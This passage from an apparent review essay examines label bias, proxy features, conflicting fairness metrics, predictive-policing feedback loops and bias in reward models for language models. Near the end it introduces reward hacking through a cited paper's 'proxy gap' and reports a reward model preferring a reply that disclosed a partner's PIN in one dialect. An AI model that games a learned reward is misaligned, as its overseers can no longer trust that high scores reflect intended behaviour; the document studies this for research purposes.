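where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. The model without the district was better at ranking the simulated offenders when ρ was negative, and the model with it was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The experiment does not settle whether a real risk score should include the district, because arrest records alone do not reveal ρ.

The same researchers also tested the idea on health care data that included a measure of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues had released the data, a synthetic copy of patient records that preserves their statistical patterns. The researchers compared two models that predicted future cost. The larger one used 150 predictors, including race, sex, age, past spending and current health, and the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model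 found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

Leaving out features reduced the harm from a bad label, even though the label stayed the same. The experiment removed demographic details and past spending together, so it does not show which contributed more to the harm. A hospital with good health data could also train on health directly. Leaving out features is more useful when no better label exists, but developers must then choose what to omit without being able to check the result.

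### Biased scores in graduate admissions

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which information to keep. The researchers used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17, and the researchers treated these scores as correct. They then created biased labels by adding a random amount, averaging b points, to each man's score and subtracting a similar amount from each woman's. They varied b from 0 to 2.5.

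Their first models used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. The researchers left out applicants' stated gender, but the embeddings revealed it almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 99.6%. To measure the resulting bias, they used language models to write a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predicted scores. In theory, the average gap in men's favour should be

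gap with unbiased labels + 2b × (rise in the estimated probability that the applicant is male)

The formula from the hiring example also applies to two versions of the same person. Changing the cues raised the probability by 91.2 percentage points on average, and the gap with unbiased labels was −0.67 points. At b = 2.5, the formula gives −0.67 + 5 × 0.912, or about 3.9 points, and the measured gaps matched the theory closely. If the programme had admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score, the proportion of women among those admitted would have fallen to about zero. Their average true score would have fallen too, because less qualified men would have displaced better qualified women.

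After the researchers replaced names and gendered words with neutral ones, a model could still predict gender from the embeddings with an area under the curve of 81.2%.

Their remedy was to base the models' inputs on what the programme wants to know about applicants. They worked with the admissions staff to draw up 396 measures, including grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of recommendation letters, and had language models score every application on them. Models trained on these measures showed almost no gap between the male and female versions. At every level of bias, these models also selected the most gender-balanced classes and those with the highest true scores. They predicted the biased labels less accurately than the embedding models did but predicted the true scores more accurately, as we would expect from the theorem if the embeddings add little information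 about merit beyond what the measures contain.

The test favoured the rubric. Staff from the programme whose scores counted as the truth helped to write it, and the artificial bias depended only on gender. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that real bias could also distort the weight a model gives to a legitimate criterion. For example, if women do more public service and the labels undervalue women, the model may learn to undervalue public service. A rubric also takes experts a lot of time to write, and one that excludes group membership cannot be used for affirmative action.

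### Bias from missing information

The gap of −0.67 points means the embedding model favoured women even when its labels were the officers' real scores. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant information correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. When they gave the model the rubric measures as well as the embeddings, the gap almost vanished, which suggests that the officers had not favoured women.

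This makes some corrections risky. One common method averages the predictions for the male and female versions of each application, so both versions get the same prediction. In this experiment, the method penalised women to offset a bias that came from missing information. The resulting classes had fewer women and weaker academic records than those chosen with the rubric.

Isley and colleagues offer a similar explanation for an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing terms such as "women's". The tool could have done this because it lacked job-relevant information correlated with gender, although most people attribute the penalty to biased hiring records.

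The finding complicates the perfect-learning test. More applications would not remove this bias, because the best possible prediction from incomplete inputs would still rely on gender, even though the label was correct. A bias that persists with unlimited data may therefore come from the inputs instead of the target.

### How proxy features amplify label bias

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used seven datasets to test how label bias and proxy features interact. They changed a fraction of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, for example by recording some high-earning women as low earners, but left the test data unaltered. For comparison, they also removed the disadvantaged group from the training data.

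The table gives results for four of the datasets. The gap is the difference between groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model identified. Proxy strength is the area under the curve for predicting the protected trait from the other features, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Data and trait | Proxy strength | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed | Gap, group removed |
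|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Label bias did great damage where the features revealed the trait and little elsewhere. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing features from the income data one at a time, label bias had less and less effect on the gap. This fits the algebra of the hiring example, in which a model that cannot tell who belongs to the group spreads the deduction over everyone. In the employment data, the model identified fewer positive cases in the advantaged group too. The gap can therefore be small even when the model has become worse for everybody.

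Removing a whole group from the training data usually did less harm than mislabelling it. With 20% of the labels changed, excluding the group produced a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, although several of the differences were well within the margin of error. Collecting more data about a disadvantaged group may therefore do little good if the labels are biased against it.

### When decisions change the data

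In the examples so far, the model's predictions did not affect the labels. In predictive policing, forecasts influence where police patrol, which changes the arrest records used to train the next model. This is closer to the causal form of Goodhart's law than the health-cost case is, because the police department's decisions change how well arrests track crime.

The outcome depends on how the department uses the forecast. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one starts with 60% of the patrols and arrests are proportional to patrols. That district produces 60% of the arrests. If the department divides patrols in proportion to arrests, the split stays at 60 to 40. If it concentrates on the apparent hot spot, say by dividing patrols in proportion to the square of arrests, the first district's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. In both cases the forecast of arrests keeps coming true,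 so checking it against new arrests would not reveal that the districts have equal crime.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that such feedback makes tests on fixed datasets unreliable, because deployment changes the data. They simulated a recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen, and assumed its designers underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Yet the algorithm that did best on that measure scored only 986 for true satisfaction, when the best available score was 56,539.

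That result comes from a toy model, and the policing studies that Osoba and colleagues cite are simulations too. LaCroix describes the policing loop without new data and adds that the communities it affects most have the least access to correcting the model. The evidence for unequal enforcement is observational. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study that compared arrests with surveys and field observation and found that the concentration of police led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. They also cite a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate how often people speed and found that the number of tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for speeding. These studies support the claim that arrests and tickets depend on where police look. To observe the whole loop, researchers would have to follow a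 department as it retrained a model on the arrests that the model's forecasts had produced.

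## Fairness as part of the objective

When an objective that mentions only accuracy produces unfair results, an obvious repair is to write fairness into it. Developers usually keep accuracy as the goal and add a constraint. For two groups, A and B, the problem becomes

minimise average error, subject to |m(A) − m(B)| ≤ ε

where m is a fairness metric, such as the share of a group that the model selects, and ε is the largest difference the developer will tolerate. Developers can impose the constraint during training, or afterwards by adjusting the thresholds at which scores lead to action.

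Adding fairness to the objective creates another specification problem, because someone must choose the fairness metric. Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires it to make each kind of error at the same rate in each group, with errors measured against the label. If the hospital in the health-care case had imposed equalized odds with high cost as the label, it would have equalised the algorithm's error rates in predicting high cost, but not necessarily in predicting medical need.

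Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, does not use the label, but in that case it would have given Black patients even fewer places. The algorithm already selected them at a higher rate than White patients, though still far below the rate their illnesses warranted.

### Why definitions of fairness conflict

Reasonable metrics can also contradict each other when the labels are correct. Suppose a lender's model flags borrowers who are likely to default. Four quantities describe its results within a group:

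- p, the base rate, is the share of borrowers who default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged borrowers who default.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of reliable borrowers whom the model flags anyway.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an identity connects them:

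FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The identity follows from counting. The model correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the whole group and makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the share of the group wrongly flagged by the share who are reliable borrowers, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate.

Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, but half of one group defaults and only a fifth of the other. The false-positive rates must then be

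1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%

A reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups and the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. The lender could lower the first group's false positive rate to 5% while keeping PPV at 0.8, but FNR would rise to 0.8. It could instead raise the second group's false positive rate to 20% while keeping FNR at 0.2, but PPV would fall to 0.5, so half the flags in that group would be wrong.

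The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. It may also be partly an illusion if the recorded base rates differ only because the label is biased. Otherwise the lender has to choose between criteria that matter to different people. An investor cares whether a flag is reliable, while a borrower who would have repaid cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged.

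### Fairness metrics as proxies

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, argue that a fairness metric is itself a simple proxy for what people usually want, which is a fair distribution of benefits and burdens. Inequality can enter when people develop their potential, when someone measures their abilities, when a model makes a prediction, or when the resulting decision helps some people more than others. A metric that compares only predictions and labels does not show which of these caused an inequality.

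One of their examples is a preventive treatment that has severe side effects and helps only people who would otherwise develop a disease. Suppose one group has a higher rate of the disease because its members have less access to nutritious food. Demographic parity would require doctors to treat fewer people in that group than need it, which would add to the original injustice.

Another problem arises when the model is less accurate for one group. A method that Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2016 can equalise error rates by partly randomising decisions. Suppose a test catches 90% of ill people in group A and 70% in group B, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both. Doctors could ignore the results for a random quarter of group A and flag a tenth of those people at random instead. The test would then catch 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% of ill people in group A, with the same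 false-positive rate as before. This would equalise the error rates without helping anyone in group B.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Weerts and colleagues note that it has less force when places are limited. If an employer can interview only ten people, wrongly rejecting someone from one group leaves a place for someone from another.

The randomised test is an example of a Goodhart effect even in the narrow sense. Equal error rates in an ordinary audit are some evidence that a test works equally well for both groups, but they stop being evidence once someone produces them by ignoring test results. The treatment example is different, because demographic parity was the wrong metric there before anyone optimised for it.

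### Constraints that harm every group

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, make a similar case with real data. They estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American adults in a national health survey. Earlier research suggested that screening benefits a typical patient only if their risk is above 1.5%, because below that level drawbacks such as time off work outweigh the expected benefit.

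The first model left out race and ethnicity. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, it estimated a diabetes risk of 1.15%, too low to recommend screening, although the rate among such patients was close to 2%. For a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, it estimated 1.9%, high enough to recommend screening, although the true rate was 1.3%. Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients missed a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients received one that was probably not worthwhile for them.

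A model that included race corrected these errors, but it recommended screening for 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. Equalising the screening rates would require lowering the threshold for white patients to about 1% and raising it for Asian patients to about 2.5%. Equalising false-negative rates would require nearly the same thresholds, 0.9% and 2.5%. Either way, some white patients would be screened even though they could expect to be worse off for it, and some Asian patients would miss screening they could expect to benefit from. These losses would not help anyone else, because the number of screenings is not fixed.

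The argument depends on 1.5% being the right threshold for everyone and on the risk estimates being correct. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show how the estimates can be wrong. When they used doctors' diagnoses but not blood tests as the label, the model underestimated the risk for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

### The case for constraints

Defenders can reply that some constraints are worth respecting whatever the results. They may argue that it is wrong to make a decision about someone because of their race, or that doing so encourages harmful beliefs about inherent differences between races. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that this position is defensible, but want its supporters to acknowledge the harm to patients.

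When resources are scarce, people may also have good reason to give up some efficiency. The same researchers described an imaginary city to 144 Americans. Half its residents were Black, and driving them to court cost more because they tended to live farther away. With a fixed budget for free rides, the city could keep 730 people from being jailed for missing a court date if 30% of the rides went to Black residents, or 710 if half did. Only 19% of respondents chose the first option. The even split was the most popular choice, although many people wanted more than half of the rides to go to Black residents. The survey was small, but few respondents cared only about the total number of people kept out of jail.

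The reply most relevant to misspecification is that using different thresholds for different groups can correct for a biased label. Suppose managers rate members of one group five points too low. A threshold of 70 then requires true merit of 75 from members of that group and 70 from everyone else. Lowering the group's threshold to 65 holds everyone to the same standard. Weerts and colleagues accept this argument when the bias affects everyone in the group about equally.

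The correction works only if the employer knows the size of the bias. Demographic parity avoids measuring the bias by assuming that the groups have equal true merit. That kind of assumption was badly wrong in the health-care case, where Black patients were sicker. The diabetes and ratings examples are compatible because moving a threshold does harm when the scores are already right, but can help when they are wrong by a known amount.

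### Whose goal sets the standard

These arguments assume that everyone agrees on what the model should predict. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, asks whose interests the prediction serves. In his example, a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees who will add most to its profits. It promotes Emily and Greg, who are White, and passes over Lakisha and Jamal, who are Black. According to an audit, the algorithm predicted that Lakisha was more likely than her colleagues to have children, and that Jamal was more likely to have elderly relatives to care for. These responsibilities might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is not biased, because it maximises profits as intended.

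Kasy argues that most definitions of bias would support the economist. Let M be what a job candidate would add to profits. One common test asks whether the people hired from two groups are equally productive on average:

E(M | hired, group A) = E(M | hired, group B)

In a simple model where the employer knows only each candidate's group, a difference means the employer could earn more by hiring more people from one group and fewer from the other. The test therefore measures departures from profit maximisation, which makes the employer's goal the standard of fairness. Kasy would instead ask how decisions affect the welfare of the people subject to them, and give extra weight to the worst off.

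The criticism does not apply to demographic parity, which makes no reference to merit. Kasy also says that conflicts between the leading definitions vanish when profits are maximised. The claim holds for perfect predictions because, by the identity above, the false-positive rate is zero in every group when PPV is 1. It does not hold for the best decisions possible with imperfect information. In the diabetes example, the best policy for patients still produced unequal false-negative rates.

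Like the lender that profits by turning away a poor district, Kasy's company has exactly the objective it intended.

### Starting from social welfare

In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) propose writing down what society wants before designing the algorithm. They start with a social welfare function, a formula that scores the outcomes of decisions for both efficiency and how they are distributed across groups. They prove that a planner who values equity would train the same predictive model as one who does not. Both would use every available feature, including group membership, even if the label were biased, as long as it carried some information about the true outcome. Concern for equity would change only the decision rule, for example by lowering the threshold for a disadvantaged group.

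This is consistent with the finding that extra features can make predictions worse when the label is biased, because the planner has beliefs about how the label relates to the truth and can correct for the bias. In the example of Anna and Ben, a planner who knew what share of offences the police detect in each neighbourhood could divide the predicted arrests by that share to recover the correct forecasts of offences. Without that knowledge, leaving out the neighbourhood might be safer.

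Rambachan and colleagues also consider private firms, some of which want to discriminate. A regulator who lets human recruiters consider more characteristics improves their predictions but also gives them more ways to screen out a group. If firms use algorithms and must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can see which characteristics predict productivity and require every firm to follow the same rule. In the model, firms may then use any predictive characteristic, and discrimination falls to zero.

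That result assumes that non-discriminatory firms want what the regulator wants. Kasy's company would pass such an audit, since it ranks employees by what they are likely to add to its profits. Disclosure exposes a firm that departs from its stated goal, but it doesn't stop a firm from pursuing a stated goal that harms other people.

### Objectives, information and principals

LaCroix uses three axes to separate these problems. The objectives axis concerns how well a formal objective captures the real goal. The information axis concerns whether people can observe, predict and check what a system does. The principals axis concerns whose interests count, including those of the people who build a system, profit from it or are affected by it. The health-care label was mainly a fault in the objective, a firm's undisclosed hiring rule is a problem of information, and the promotion example is a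 conflict between principals.

Progress on one axis can set back progress on another. For instance, consulting more groups may make it harder to write an objective that satisfies them all. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a matter of governance and asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Institutions have to keep answering that question as systems and circumstances change, and affected communities need ways to contest the answers.

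The lender's dilemma supports this conclusion, since data cannot settle whether the lender owes more to its investors or to reliable borrowers. But a well-governed institution still needs to specify its objective well. A hospital board that included patients might agree to help the sickest people first and still approve cost as the label, because it looked like a reasonable measure of need. An analysis of the objective could show the board that the label did not serve its goal and what each group would lose under each fairness constraint, though the board would still have to choose the goal.

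### Rewards learned from ratings

Language models add a further difficulty because part of their objective is often learned. People, or another AI model, compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred reply a higher score. They then train the language model to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved before this training.

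Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the "proxy gap" for a prompt x and a reply y as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where r* is the reward the developers intended and r̃ is the one the reward model gives. Human ratings create a gap because they compress many people's differing values into a single score. When AI models do the rating, the score also picks up their blind spots.

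Above all, r̃ needs to rank replies to the same prompt in the intended order. If a reward model adds five points to every reply to a certain prompt, this changes the gap but not the ranking, so the language model should learn the same behaviour. Some measures of bias in reward models are therefore more informative than others.

### Dialect and reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They translated the prompts and replies from mainstream English into African American Language, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. On average, the models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often after translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model correctly preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream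 English, but preferred a reply that disclosed the PIN when the exchange was in African American Language.

The researchers also kept the prompt in African American Language and compared the scores for the same reply in both dialects. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. A language model learns from comparisons between replies to the same prompt, so it would learn from these scores to answer in mainstream English.

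Part of the effect may come from the translations, which can sound unnatural. When Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two had no clear preference. However, these texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they differed from what reward models normally score.

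A later experiment also suggests that the penalty is not uniform. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in both dialects, followed by the same correct answer. Eight models gave significantly different scores, but which dialect scored higher depended on the task. On average, scores were higher in standard English for algorithm problems and in the African American dialect for logic and planning problems, and all the effects were small. These differences are between prompts, so by themselves they should have little influence on which replies a language model learns to give.

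Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, also compared scores across prompts. They applied demographic parity to eight reward models and found significant gaps in all of them. Their groups were eight academic disciplines, represented by abstracts of research papers that they assumed were equally good. A lower average score for economics than for physics is weak evidence of how a model treats the groups people usually worry about.

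### Stereotypes that cancel out

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models. In one test, the models scored two continuations of a short text, one that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. The reward model Skywork-8B preferred the anti-stereotypical continuation in 36% of pairs about gender, 42% about occupations, 57% about race and 60% about religion. These biases nearly cancelled out, so its overall rate of about 49% looked neutral. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite.

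Two measures of gender bias also gave conflicting results. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed only the pronouns in sentences about people at work, the model ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between the male and female versions. But in the stereotype test, it preferred gender stereotypes more strongly than any of the other four models did. A developer who used the pronoun test as a fairness constraint would have approved the model.

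Avoiding stereotypes could also conflict with giving relevant replies. Of the five models, InternLM2-7B had the strongest overall preference for anti-stereotypical continuations, but when choosing between a stereotype and an irrelevant sentence, it chose the irrelevant one in 56% of pairs. The other four models chose the relevant sentence in 87–95% of pairs. However, when the researchers explicitly instructed InternLM2-7B to continue the text, it chose the irrelevant sentence in only about 13% of pairs, and its overall preference for anti-stereotypical continuations reversed.
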